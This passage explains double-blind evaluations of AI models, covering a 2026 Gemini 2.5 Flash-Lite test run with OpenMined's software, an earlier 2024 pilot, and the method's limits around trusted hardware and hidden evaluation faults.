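Google DeepMind has since tried the idea on a commercial model. Isaac, Messing and Lum (2026) announced tests of a lightweight Gemini model on 27 August in *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations*. OpenMined, the nonprofit that supplied the software, reports in *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model* that the auditing organisation AVERI and Singapore's AI Safety Institute ran unreleased questions on Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite. The testers could not see the model's weights, and Google could not see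 the questions or the answers.

The Gemini test was an advance on the 2024 pilot by OpenMined, Anthropic and UK AISI. The pilot used biology questions, but they came from a public dataset and the model was GPT-2, an old public model, so neither side had a secret to protect. The 2026 announcements do not state what the Gemini questions were about. NIST is also working with OpenMined on evaluations that protect both developers and data owners.

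Both sides still have to trust the technology. The Gemini tests ran in Google's own cloud, so the evaluators relied on security technology from the company whose model they were testing. Schnabl and colleagues acknowledge that users must trust the maker of the secure hardware, and researchers have found ways to attack such systems. Running the test on several makers' hardware would make the result harder to fake, but hazardous questions could then leak from more places.

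Sealing a test can also hide mistakes. The American and British testers of o1 noticed that the model was mishandling software tools and wrote workarounds. An evaluator who receives only one overall score might mistake that kind of fault for a lack of ability. In the Gemini pilot, Google could not read the answers, so it would need the evaluator's help to fix any dangerous ones.

The method suits fixed sets of questions best, because an enclave cannot watch a novice at a laboratory bench.
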